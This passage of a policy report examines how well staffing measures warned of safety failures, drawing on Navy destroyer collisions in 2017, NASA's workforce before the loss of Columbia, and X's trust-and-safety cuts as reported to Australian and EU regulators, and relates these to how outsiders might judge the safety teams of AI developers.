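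In emails from 2022, some Navy officials agreed that the reports could be misleading for nuclear posts, but they asked for a separate table without the rule instead of a corrected report. According to the recommendation tracker for GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024), the Navy had not shown by May 2026 that it had removed the rules from its reports to Congress.

Fill has a different weakness, since it depends on which posts are counted. The Navy studies a ship's workload to determine how many posts it requires, but funds only some of them. Until February 2021, it tracked its crews against the funded posts. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) gives monthly averages for enlisted crews in the surface fleet, which are the basis for the last row of this table.

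| | October 2016 | August 2017 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded posts ÷ required posts | 94% | 94% | 91% |
| Filled posts ÷ required posts | 92% | 88% | 85% |
| Filled posts ÷ funded posts | 98% | 93% | 93% |

Crews were as full in September 2020 as in August 2017 relative to funded posts, but smaller relative to their workload, because funding covered fewer of the required posts. On the Army's scale for available strength, 93% would be level 1 and 88% would be level 2. Even 88% was probably too high, since GAO reported in May 2017 that the Navy's workload studies did not count all the work on board.

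Both measures had been falling before the collisions. From October 2016 to August 2017, the share of posts filled dropped by about five percentage points, whichever set of posts is counted. These figures are averages for the whole surface fleet, so they don't show how many sailors either destroyer was missing.

### What the Navy knew beforehand

GAO had questioned the size of crews for years. Its *Military Readiness* (2010) urged the Navy to reassess the measures and assumptions behind its crewing and training requirements. USNI News' *Readiness of U.S. Ships in Japan Focus of USS John S. McCain* (2017) describes a May 2015 GAO report that found no dedicated training periods in the schedules of cruisers, destroyers and amphibious ships based in Japan. As a result, the crews lacked some of the training and certifications they needed.

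On 18 May 2017, a month before the first collision, GAO warned that the Navy's policy of smaller crews might be leaving sailors overburdened and working long hours. Maintenance costs had also risen by more than the Navy saved on personnel. The Washington Examiner's *Navy ships plagued by overworked, undertrained crews, GAO finds* reports GAO findings that crews at times worked 100 hours a week.

A certification records that a crew has met the Navy's standard in an area such as seamanship, and it expires unless the crew renews it. In January 2015, 7% of the warfare certifications of cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired. By June 2017, 37% had expired, and CNN (2017) reported that more than two-thirds of those had been out of date for at least five months. Eight of the 11 ships had expired seamanship certifications, according to The Maritime Executive.

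The figures for June 2017 became public only in September, after both collisions, but they came from the Navy's own data, so the Navy could have seen the increase as it happened. In August 2017 a U.S. Navy memorandum described the two fatal collisions as part of a "disturbing trend" that included two less serious accidents: the grounding of USS Antietam in January and USS Lake Champlain's collision with a fishing boat in May.

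The warnings reached people who could have acted. The Defense Department wrote in response to the 2015 report that the Navy was "well aware of the risk" of basing ships overseas. The Navy had accepted the risk to give military commanders the presence they wanted. Since 2006 it had doubled the number of ships based overseas, according to GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2017). It had also lengthened deployments, shortened training periods and put off maintenance to meet demand.

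When Admiral John Richardson, then head of the Navy, presented the Navy's internal review in November 2017, American Security Today quoted him as saying that growing pressure to meet operational demands had led commanders to "rationalize declining standards". The reviewers wanted "firebreaks" in the way the Navy prepares and deploys its ships, to stop standards from sliding. These would limit the choices of whoever decides whether a ship sails, while a readiness report only gives that person information.

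### Causes and background conditions

USS Fitzgerald collided with the merchant ship ACX Crystal in June 2017, and seven sailors died. On 21 August, USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The McCain's crew believed they had lost steering, and the destroyer turned into the tanker's path while they tried to regain control.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the second collision in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019). It found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the destroyer, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. The NTSB also examined other safety issues, including the transfer of steering between control stations, the design of the bridge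 controls and the watch team's fatigue, as USNI Blog noted.

Crew size is not part of the stated probable cause. Naval Safety Command described a full bridge team of 14 that included the commanding officer, yet the crew was unprepared for the situation. A headcount on the bridge that morning would not have revealed a problem, but testing whether the team knew how to transfer steering might have.

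A 33-member team spent 60 days on the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017). Paradies (2017), in *Monday Accidents & Lessons Learned*, criticised the review for blaming the crews, and quoted its finding of "fundamental failures" in each incident. The disagreement is partly about whether to stop at the error on the bridge that made one ship turn when it did, or to look further back to the poor oversight that made its crew likely to make such an error.

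Fatigue linked the crews' working conditions to their mistakes. GAO wrote that the NTSB had cited fatigue as a contributing cause of both collisions, and that watchstanders on both ships had slept little or not at all the night before. At the time, the Navy had no programme to ensure that crews got enough rest.

Crew shortages and the demand for ships at sea are better described as background conditions than as direct causes of the collisions. GAO went further in 2024 and wrote that crewing shortfalls had contributed to the collisions. This is plausible, because sailors in a smaller crew each have more work and sleep less. But a bad watch schedule can also exhaust a full crew. We cannot tell from fleet averages how much less the crews of these two destroyers slept because of the shortages.

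### Crewing and fatigue since 2017

The Navy improved training sooner than it improved crewing. By December 2018 it had made significant progress toward training crews to its standards before they deployed, according to GAO's *Navy and Marine Corps* (2018). Crews did not grow relative to their workload, and by September 2020 their average shortfall was 15%.

In a 2020 survey of recently deployed officers, GAO estimated that 14% had slept at least seven hours a day on their latest deployment, while 67% had slept five hours or less. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2023) reports an average of 5.25 hours across the surface force, based on voluntary Navy surveys. Navy policy is to give sailors at least 7.5 hours for sleep. Sailors named their workload as the main cause of poor sleep, followed by their mattresses. GAO considered shortages of sailors and of skills a root cause of overwork.

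By late 2023 the Navy was nearly 14,000 enlisted sailors short of what it needed to properly crew its carriers, surface ships and attack submarines, according to Defense News' *How a sailor shortage is crippling ship maintenance at sea*. *Military Readiness* (Maurer, 2026) summarised GAO's more recent work for a Senate subcommittee in March 2026. In a GAO survey of Navy ships' second-in-command officers, 63% said their crew numbers made repairs at sea moderately to extremely difficult. Officials also told GAO that the Navy did not track how many of a ship's assigned sailors were unavailable because of illness or temporary duty elsewhere. The Army's personnel rating, by contrast, counts only available soldiers.

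Maurer also described a 2025 collision between the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and a merchant ship. The Navy's investigators considered fatigue a key factor, and people on board described a "just get it done" atmosphere. Nobody was injured, but the carrier suffered considerable damage. This is some evidence that conditions GAO had documented for years were still contributing to accidents, though one collision can't show whether fatigue had made accidents more frequent.

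### Hindsight and the ships that did not collide

The existence of a GAO warning before the 2017 collisions is weak evidence that anyone could have used it to predict them, because GAO issues many warnings and those not followed by an accident are easy to forget. Maurer's testimony covers aircraft, helicopters, barracks, missile defence and fuel supplies as well as ships. It refers to nearly 200 recommendations, more than 150 of which the Defense Department had not fully carried out. If a helicopter had crashed in 2017 instead, investigators could probably have found a warning about helicopters.

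The 2015 warning was more specific than most. It concerned the lack of training on ships based in Japan, where both the Fitzgerald and the McCain were based. The NTSB's later findings on the McCain included insufficient training. Navy Times (2017) reported that GAO had begun the research for its September testimony months before the fatal collisions.

A stricter test is to count the ships that had the same warning signs but no accident. Readiness ratings for individual ships are generally secret, but seamanship certifications allow a rough check. In June 2017, eight of the 11 cruisers and destroyers in Japan had expired seamanship certifications. Even if the Fitzgerald and the McCain were both among the eight, the other six had no fatal collision that summer. Predicting a fatal collision for every ship with an expired certification would therefore have been wrong at least three times out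 of four.

Even if both destroyers were among the eight ships with expired certifications, that would be weak evidence that the certifications predict risk. If two of the 11 ships were chosen at random, the chance that both had expired certifications would be 8/11 × 7/10, or about 51%. Two collisions among 11 ships are too few to show whether the certifications are an excellent guide to risk or no guide at all. A better test, like the comparisons of shifts within a hospital, would follow all the Navy's surface ships month by month and count near misses and groundings as well as fatal collisions.

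Crew size did not track the worst accidents closely. The Navy had filled a smaller share of required posts in September 2020 than in the summer of 2017, when the fatal collisions happened. Better training may have made up for some of the missing sailors. If so, certifications would be a better warning sign than headcount, since they are closer to measuring what a crew can do. But collisions of this kind are so rare that chance explains the pattern equally well.

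The certifications were the Navy's own minimum standard, and 37% of them had lapsed in the Japan-based crews. That was enough to justify acting without predicting which ship would collide. If the alarm had been false, a crew would have spent time at sea or in port practising seamanship it was already supposed to have mastered. Taking ships off patrol to do this would have been a real drawback, since commanders wanted them at sea, but the safety checks were overdue whether or not an accident was coming.

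## NASA's shuttle safety workforce before the loss of Columbia

NASA's space shuttle programme employed engineers and inspectors to check other people's work, so they are a closer parallel to an AI developer's safety team than nurses or sailors are. The programme lost more than 40% of its workforce between 1993 and 2002, and several reviewers warned that safety was suffering. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and damaged the left wing, which let superheated air inside during re-entry.

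In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave NASA's history and organisation as much weight as the foam that struck the shuttle's wing. The Board described deep staff cuts and safety staff who had little power of their own. Hiring could have reversed the cuts, but it would not have given safety staff the power to stop a flight.

### The cuts

NASA's budget was flat for most of the 1990s, and the agency gave the International Space Station priority over the shuttle. In 1991 it set a goal of saving 3–5% of the shuttle budget each year. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA was reacting to a perception that it had overreacted to the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, and that its many layers of safety inspection had become bloated and costly.

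The table uses the Board's figures for the whole shuttle workforce and for flights per financial year. The last row is the ratio of the two.

| | 1993 | 1997 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 2,195 | 1,759 | 1,718 |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 17,281 | 16,253 | 15,744 |
| Total | 30,091 | 19,476 | 18,012 | 17,462 |
| Flights | 7 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Workers per flight (approximate) | 4,300 | 2,400 | 2,600 | 4,400 |

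More than four-fifths of the fall in headcount had happened by 1997, over five years before the accident. Between 1999 and 2002, headcount fell by only about 3%. Someone relying on this measure would have been most alarmed in the mid-1990s and seen little change just before Columbia's last flight. The number of workers per flight was slightly higher in 2002 than in 1993 because NASA was flying less often. But counting flights understates the work, since the ageing shuttles needed more maintenance. The table doesn't list safety staff separately, so their share of the workforce can't be calculated from it.

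The Board's account of the safety cuts is mostly qualitative. In March 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, described the shuttle as "a mature and reliable system" and recommended reducing NASA's safety, reliability and quality assurance work "without reducing safety". In October 1996 NASA hired United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, to run much of the shuttle's operations. The company took over many inspections that NASA employees had carried out.

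NASA's own staff would inspect less of the shuttle hardware and instead follow the contractor's work through audits, reviews and performance figures. NASA called this a move from "oversight" to "insight". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones took over the management of the contract.

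These cuts were large, but they did not directly cause the loss of Columbia. The Board discussed quality assurance in a chapter on matters that turned out to be "not directly related to the cause of this accident". NASA already knew that foam came off the tank, and more inspections would not have shown managers how dangerous it was.

### Warnings and rehiring

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, objected to the Kraft report in 1995, within two months of its release. It wrote that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". In November 1996, however, the panel reviewed the new contract and concluded that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks, which would have reassured anyone relying on it for warnings.

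Some warnings came from inside NASA. José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton in August 1995 to defend having government and contractor teams check each other's work. Early in 1996 Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle programme at NASA headquarters, resigned over a plan to move its management to Johnson Space Center in Houston. NASA had managed the shuttle from Johnson before the Challenger accident, and O'Connor called the change a safety issue. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that the move had revived some of the old rivalries and communication problems between centres. O'Connor would have been one departure among thousands in a turnover rate, but his stated reason identified a real weakness seven years before the loss of Columbia.

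Roy Bridges, the director of Kennedy Space Center, threatened to resign unless NASA reversed the cuts to his staff, especially safety staff. A turnover rate counts only people who leave, so it would not have reflected his threat.

After two close calls on a shuttle flight in July 1999, NASA commissioned a review by the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team (2000), which reported three years before the loss of Columbia. Its chairman, Henry McDonald, later told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that inspectors had found similar wiring damage in every shuttle and that NASA had grounded the fleet for repairs (McDonald, 2003). The team had a "major concern" that safety processes were eroding, mainly because NASA had reduced resources and staff. In some important technical areas, NASA had only one person with the necessary knowledge. The team wanted more people, preferably NASA employees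 rather than contractors, and wanted NASA's safety organisation to become an independent overseer again instead of a "safety auditor".

According to NASA, the report fully endorsed further flights once the agency had dealt with the most urgent recommendations. SpaceNews counted 81 recommendations across eleven technical areas, including wiring, software and safety. A reader in 2000 could reasonably have concluded from the report that the programme was under strain, but not that foam would destroy a shuttle.

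In 2000, NASA's leaders accepted that staff cuts had gone too far, stopped them and announced that the human space flight centres would immediately hire several hundred people. But according to the Board's figures, the number of NASA employees on the shuttle rose only from 1,777 in 1999 to 1,786 in 2000, and was down to 1,718 in 2002. The hiring announcement was therefore a poor guide to how many people worked on the shuttle, perhaps because the new staff joined other programmes or replaced people who had left.

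### Power to stop a flight

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA and enough staff to oversee the work. NASA created the office in 1986 but did not give it direct authority. Safety staff at the space centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they oversaw. In effect, the shuttle programme decided how much safety work to fund. GAO criticised this arrangement in 1990, before most of the staff cuts, so a lack of staff can't fully explain the safety organisation's weakness.

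At Johnson, one safety manager held four roles spanning the space centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. Before each launch he ran a safety review for headquarters. He also advised the shuttle programme on safety, and so had to independently assess his own activities. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described the division of responsibility as confused "in a manner that almost defies explanation".

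NASA's headquarters safety office signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, which suggests that it could have refused. But NASA's safety organisation could not carry out detailed analyses of its own. In meetings, its staff had to either approve the shuttle programme's work or argue against people who almost always had more information. In 2002, a RAND-supported task force told NASA that it had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt critical work. The task force proposed that an independent safety body hold one of three "keys" needed for a launch.

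O'Connor, who had once resigned over safety, returned to NASA in 2002 as its head of safety. At the review before the mission that preceded Columbia's, he asked for an assessment of the danger from foam, according to an engineering manager's email. NASA flew both missions without a fix for the foam.

The Board also found that the shuttle had 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and that NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them because it could not redesign or replace the part. More than 36% of these waivers had gone ten years without review. Like the expired certifications on Navy ships in Japan, the unreviewed waivers were evidence of missed checks that managers could have seen before the accident, and they reflect the oversight NASA achieved more directly than any count of employees.

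### The requests for images

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. The next morning, engineers who reviewed the launch footage saw debris strike the left wing, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. One had lost track of the shuttle, one was out of focus and one showed only the top of the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board linked NASA's declining ability to film launches to budget cuts and a smaller camera team, so the staff cuts were probably one reason the engineers needed more pictures.

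Bob Page, who led the footage review, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, for images of the wing in orbit, which the military could provide. Hale agreed to look into it. That afternoon, before any analysis had begun, senior managers indicated that they saw no safety issue and that the work could wait until after the holiday weekend. Boeing engineers worked through the weekend anyway. On Sunday Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, asked by email whether the crew would inspect the wing, but he never got an answer.

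By Monday the engineers assessing the damage also wanted images. On Tuesday Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, told a meeting that the foam strike did not matter much while Columbia was in orbit, because little could be done about it. She was more interested in whether NASA had been right to keep flying after earlier foam strikes. NASA engineers and managers made three separate requests for images during the flight, and the shuttle's managers decided not to get any.

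Managers decided not to seek pictures that could have shown dangerous damage to Columbia's wing, so engineers had to prove the danger without them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that this reversed the burden of proof, because managers should have had to show that the shuttle was safe.

More staff would probably not have changed the decision to forgo images of the wing. NASA noticed the foam strike within a day, and the Board thought the right engineers were working on it. Several people saw the need for images and said so, but ten more would have had to ask the same managers. An engineer with the authority to order the images would not have needed those managers' approval. Images alone would not have saved the crew, since NASA would still have needed to repair the wing or rescue the astronauts. Managers had assumed, without studying the question, that neither was possible.

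Safety staff were on the team assessing the damage, in the room that provided engineering support for the mission, and on the management team, but the Board wrote that they were "largely silent". The managers therefore mostly overruled engineers, not safety staff, and a formal power to stop the mission would have helped only if the safety staff had been willing to use it. The Board blamed their silence on a lack of resources and expertise independent of the shuttle programme. This is plausible, because it is hard to challenge a manager who funds your work and has better information than you do.

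A headcount would have shown safety staff in all three places where people discussed the foam strike, and it would have been the same if those staff had had the authority to order images of the wing. An AI developer can also change its safety team's authority without changing the team's size, for example by putting safety under research, as OpenAI has done. To judge that authority, outsiders would need to know who sets the team's budget, whether the team can delay a release when product managers object, and whether it has ever done so. Even then, a team that has never delayed a release may have found no problem serious enough to justify a delay.

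### Expertise as a condition of authority

The cuts also removed expertise. Even with the authority to stop a flight, a safety officer needs expertise to know when to do it. The Board criticised "chronic understaffing" in the safety organisation as well as its lack of independence. It wrote that years of cuts and outsourcing had stripped NASA of the experience and hands-on knowledge that once made safety oversight possible. Board members quoted by Warwick, a FlightGlobal journalist, emphasised different parts of the problem. John Logsdon said the cuts had left too little margin for robust operations, while Stephen Turcotte said "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

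The damage assessment is the best evidence that lost expertise mattered. A Boeing engineer used a model called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam had penetrated the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Engineers had tested Crater only on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but the team discounted the result, partly because the model usually overestimated damage. For the reinforced panels on the wing's edge, where the foam actually hit, the team extrapolated from old tests with ice and concluded that the foam would not have broken through.

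The engineer had formal training and Boeing's certification, but had used the Crater model only twice before and had doubts about using it here. On earlier missions, more experienced engineers in Huntington Beach, California, had performed or supervised these analyses. Boeing was moving the work to Houston, and this was the first mission in which the California engineers were not directly involved. Nobody asked for their help, though the Board thought they might have warned against using Crater so far outside its limits.

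The Navy's measures of fill and fit would both have looked fine, because a certified person was doing the job. A record of turnover in that small group would have revealed the problem. In a risk assessment completed in October 2002, the shuttle programme predicted that the move would increase the risk to shuttle missions until the end of 2003, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. NASA and United Space Alliance made a plan to manage the transition but did not fully carry it out.

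This was a much better warning than the fall in the total workforce. It came three months before Columbia's launch and identified the group that later misjudged the damage. This gave managers a specific reason to check that group's work, which they could have done by calling the engineers in California. The warning did not predict a foam strike, and it applied to every mission in 2003.

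## X's cuts to safety staff and the regulators who asked for the numbers

After the loss of Columbia, investigators could work out NASA's staffing from the agency's own records, but outsiders rarely get that kind of access to a technology company. X, formerly Twitter, is a partial exception because Australia and the European Union have used legal powers to make it report on the people who keep harmful material off its platform.

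Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022. *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) describes how most of Twitter's workers were then laid off or resigned, including many in trust and safety, the work of setting and enforcing rules about what users may post. The company also disbanded the outside council that advised it on moderation.

### The Australian notice

Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, regulates online safety and earlier started Twitter's public policy work in the country. In *Twitter must come clean on how it is tackling online hate*, published by Tech Policy Press, she wrote that the company had cut its trust and safety staff deeply and that she aimed to find out by how much.

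Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the Commissioner can require an online service to report, in the form her notice specifies, on how far it meets the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, a set of minimum standards. The company must answer as fully as it can, and a court can fine it if it doesn't. According to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*, the Commissioner can use a notice to require one report or a series, and can publish summaries of the answers.

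The eSafety Commissioner sent Twitter a notice for a single report on 21 June 2023. According to eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024), she asked what the company was doing about online hate and how it enforced its policy on hateful conduct. The notice covered 24 January 2022 to 31 May 2023, which included about nine months under the old owners and seven under Musk.

The Commissioner published X's answers in January 2024. The table uses the reductions reported in eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* and sets each group's size before the purchase at 100.

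| Staff | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff worldwide | 100 | about 67 |
| Safety engineers | 100 | 20 |
| Moderators employed directly by X | 100 | fewer than 50 |
| Public policy staff worldwide | 100 | just over 20 |

The first row alone would be misleading. The Commissioner's categories show that X lost a third of its trust and safety staff overall but four-fifths of the engineers among them. If engineers had made up 10 of every 100 trust and safety staff, they would account for 8 of the 33 people lost, and 25 of the other 90, or 28%, would also have gone. A company could therefore report a moderate overall cut after losing most of the people who build and repair its safety tools.

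Readers also need counts of both direct employees and contractors to know how many people are checking posts. When a company moves moderation to an outside firm, it employs fewer moderators, but the number at work may not fall. Ending such a contract reduces the number at work but not the number the company employs.

The share of X's staff working in trust and safety probably rose despite the cuts, which would have made it a misleading measure of safety capacity. If X's total workforce fell by half while trust and safety fell by a third, the share rose by a third. For example, a company with 100 employees, 30 of them in trust and safety, would end up with 50 employees and 20 in trust and safety, so its share would rise from 30% to 40%. This is only a rough guide to X, since the two headcounts may treat contractors differently, but it shows that the safety share can rise while a company loses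 many of its safety staff.

The figures compare headcounts at two dates, so they do not give a turnover rate either. Anyone who joined after the purchase offsets someone who left. If X hired any trust and safety staff in those months, more than a third of the original team had left.

The figures came too late to serve as an early warning. The Commissioner sent her notice eight months after the purchase and published the results about seven months after that, long after the layoffs had been in the news. The results added details of the layoffs' size and distribution.

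### Penalties for incomplete answers

X has incurred a penalty for its poor response to a notice from the Commissioner, dated 22 February 2023, about child sexual exploitation and abuse material. The notice contained 31 questions, and Twitter had 35 days to answer them. The penalty did not relate to X's later answers about hate speech.

X replied on the deadline, 29 March. eSafety's *Service Provider Notification to X Corp* (2023) lists 14 questions that X did not answer properly and says the company left some boxes blank. The Commissioner sent follow-up questions eight days after the reply and received further answers on 5 May. She concluded from these that X had held much of the missing information all along.

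In September 2023 the eSafety Commissioner issued X an infringement notice for A$610,500. eSafety reported that X did not pay and asked a court to review whether the Commissioner could rely on her original notice. She began a separate case to have a court impose a penalty.

The Commissioner had addressed her notice to Twitter, Inc., which merged into X Corp. on 15 March 2023, two weeks before the answers were due. X argued that the duty to answer had not passed to the new company. The Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024. According to eSafety, Inman Grant said that if the argument had succeeded, a foreign company might have been able to escape its obligations in Australia by merging with another. X appealed and lost in 2025.

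The case ended on 21 May 2026, when X admitted the breach and agreed to pay a penalty of A$650,000, plus A$100,000 towards the Commissioner's legal costs. Wheelahan (2026) approved the penalty in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*, where the maximum was A$687,500. He accepted that the breach was short, that this was the first such notice to Twitter, and that the questions took considerable time and resources to answer. He still wanted a penalty near the maximum so that a large company would not treat it as a cost of doing business.

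A$650,000 probably does not achieve this by itself, since Musk had agreed to pay $44 billion for the company. The penalty also came more than three years after the deadline, while the missing answers had arrived 37 days late. The follow-up letter did far more than the court case to get the information. But X might have ignored the letter without a law behind it, and the litigation established that a merger does not cancel a notice. For a regulator who wants staffing figures in time to act on them, the power to ask again quickly is probably more useful than a somewhat larger fine.

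The court also kept X's answers to the February notice confidential. The answers described how X detects abuse material, and Wheelahan accepted that publishing them could help people evade its systems. Staffing totals carry much less of that risk, since knowing that 20 of every 100 safety engineers remained is less likely to help an attacker.

The Commissioner has also questioned several companies about the same subject, which lets readers compare them. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2023) has summaries for Google, Twitter and TikTok and a section on the languages the companies operate in. In March 2024, according to eSafety, she sent notices about terrorist and violent extremist material to six companies, including X.

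### Moderators by language in the European Union

Article 42 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to publish regular reports on the people they assign to content moderation, even if no regulator asks. Platforms must break the numbers down by official EU language and describe the moderators' qualifications, training and support.

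X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September gives a total of 1,275 people and lists their main working languages. The report uses the format X had before the EU introduced standard templates.

| Main language | Moderators |
|---|---|
| English | 1,117 |
| German | 69 |
| French | 67 |
| Spanish | 15 |
| Portuguese | 5 |
| Italian | 1 |
| Bulgarian | 1 |

English speakers make up 88% of the team. A second list counts moderators who can also work in another language, and adds Croatian, Greek, Irish, Latvian and Polish, mostly with one person each. Together the lists cover 12 of the EU's 24 official languages, with Dutch and Swedish among those missing. X's moderators handle reports from all over the world, so the 1,117 English speakers don't work only, or even mainly, on European posts. The law produced a worldwide headcount sorted by European languages, which doesn't show how much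 moderation European users receive.

These figures cannot be used to extend the Australian ones to a later date, because they count different groups of staff. The Commissioner counted all trust and safety staff and, separately, the moderators X employed directly. The 1,275 are content moderators, some of whom work for outside firms. A reader who compared the numbers directly could mistake the change of definition for a cut.

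X also reports how long its moderators have been in their current role. The table below combines some of X's one-year bands.

| Years in current role | People |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 422 |
| 1 to 3 | 433 |
| 3 to 5 | 238 |
| 5 or more | 236 |

These rows add up to 1,329, which is 54 (4%) more than the stated size of the team. The difference may come from counting on different dates, but it suggests that X didn't reconcile the tables before publishing them.

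The table gives a rough idea of turnover, which the law does not require X to report. About 32% of the people listed had been in their role for less than a year. If the team stayed the same size, about a third of its posts were refilled in that time. True turnover would be higher if some people joined and left within the year, and lower if the team grew or many of the newcomers had moved from other moderation jobs at X. An AI developer could publish the same table for its safety team without naming anyone.

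X says it trains moderators through a classroom course followed by supervised work on live cases, with quality checks and same-day coaching after mistakes. This does not measure how well they work. As an indicator of errors, X uses the number of appeals against its removals of content and how many of those succeed. These appeals can reveal posts that moderators wrongly removed, but not hateful posts that they wrongly left up. A depleted team that removed less would get fewer appeals and could look more accurate.

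Headcount also leaves out moderation by software. X's *TERREG Report 2025* describes a system that combines machine learning, simpler rules and large language models. A platform with such a system could lose moderators without losing the same share of its capacity. This defence of the cuts after 2022 is less convincing because X also cut its safety engineers by 80%. X says that its engineers investigate when an automated system behaves oddly, so fewer engineers should mean slower repairs, unless engineers from other teams took over the work.

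The standard templates make such reports easier to compare because every company now has to supply the same data in machine-readable form. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* (2026) reported that very large platforms' first reports using the templates were due at the end of February 2026 and covered the period from July 2025 onwards. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), for example, comes with eleven data files, including one on human resources. The template separates a company's own moderators from external ones, as the Australian Commissioner did, and has another table on the accuracy of automated systems.

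Even before the templates, researchers could compare the number of moderators with the amount of work. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* combined the moderator figures that six platforms published under the DSA with estimates of how much content each language produces. The smaller platforms had no moderators for the national languages of millions of EU users. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English. This measure resembles the ratio of available to required health workers, but the volume of posts in a language is only a rough guide to how many of them break the rules.

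### Hate speech after the purchase

Hickey and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether harm followed the cuts. They studied posts from 1 January 2022 to 9 June 2023, almost the same period that the Australian notice covered, so staffing figures can be compared with an independent measure of harm at the same company.

The researchers sampled English-language posts for 25 minutes a day and kept those containing a term from a list of hateful words. They used a Google tool that scores the toxicity of text to remove milder posts and sexually explicit ones, in which the terms often had another meaning. When they read 100 of the remaining posts, 91 were clearly harmful, compared with 44 out of 100 before the filter. To check whether users were simply posting more, they also collected ordinary posts that contained "thing", "any" or "tell".

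| Weekly average (estimated) | Before the purchase | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with hate speech | 2,179 | 3,246 | about +50% |
| Racist posts | 579 | 822 | +42% |
| Homophobic posts | 1,310 | 1,737 | about +30% |
| Transphobic posts | 115 | 418 | about +260% |
| Ordinary posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |

Hate speech increased much more than ordinary posts did, and the rise lasted until at least May 2023, so it was more than a brief reaction to the news. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), an earlier study of the first weeks after the purchase, had found a sharper jump, with the average daily proportion of hate speech quadrupling among users who had posted hateful tweets that autumn.

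Musk claimed in December 2022 that people were seeing less hate speech. Hickey and colleagues could not test this directly because they had no data on views from before he bought Twitter. They used likes instead and found that weekly likes on hateful posts rose by 70%. The comparison with ordinary posts is less reliable, because the paper gives the rise in likes on those posts as 4% in one place and 24% in another, while its weekly averages imply 32%. All three figures are below 70%, but the number of posts is stronger evidence than the likes.

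Hate speech on Twitter began to rise just before Musk took over, when the company still had its old moderation team, which makes the rise harder to attribute to the staff cuts. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have expected looser rules because Musk had said he would reduce moderation. If so, his announcement started the increase, and the loss of staff could at most have prolonged or enlarged it.

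Several other things changed in the same months. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) notes that, besides reducing moderation capacity, the new leadership relaxed the rules and let some suspended users return. Reinstating an account can make its old posts visible again, so hateful material may increase even if moderators work as hard as before. The United States held midterm elections shortly after the purchase. Some users left for rival platforms, which may have changed who was posting.

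The figures on transphobic posts show how hard it is to separate these causes. In April 2023 X deleted protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy. The same month, a Bud Light beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman led to a boycott and a large spike in hate speech. Hickey and colleagues still found a 44% rise in overall hate speech after excluding the worst week. But a general shortage of moderators doesn't readily explain why transphobic posts rose about six times as much as racist ones. A specific policy, a political dispute or both probably contributed.

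Some kinds of abuse did not clearly increase. The researchers looked for groups of accounts that posted in suspiciously similar ways, a common sign of spam and propaganda campaigns, and found no significant change in how much these accounts posted. In another test, they found signs that more bot-like accounts were active after the purchase. If the size of the safety team had determined the amount of abuse on X, one would expect a clearer increase in these measures too.

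Independent experts disagreed about how much the study shows. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Hate speech has increased by 50 % on the social network X* (2025), Daniel Gayo Avello called the study solid and thought it supported the case for moderators. Amalia Álvarez Benjumea said it lacked an adequate comparison group. The ordinary posts account for growth in activity on X, but they cannot show what would have happened to hate speech without the takeover. The Queensland researchers had a comparison group of 28 hospitals outside the new staffing rule. A comparable test for X would follow another platform, ideally one that kept its staff and rules, through the same elections and controversies. Walter Quattrociocchi pointed to research suggesting that toxic behaviour online is fairly stable over time and across platforms, whatever their policies.

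The cuts may well have increased hate speech, but there is no sound way to estimate by how much. The staff shrank to two-thirds of its earlier size while hateful posts rose to about one and a half times their earlier number, so there were about 2.25 times as many per person. That is a large rise in workload even if the cuts caused none of the extra posts. With headcounts for only two dates, nobody can check whether hate speech rose faster in the weeks after a layoff. Monthly staffing figures would allow that comparison, though they would not separate the effect of a layoff from that of rule changes made in the same week.

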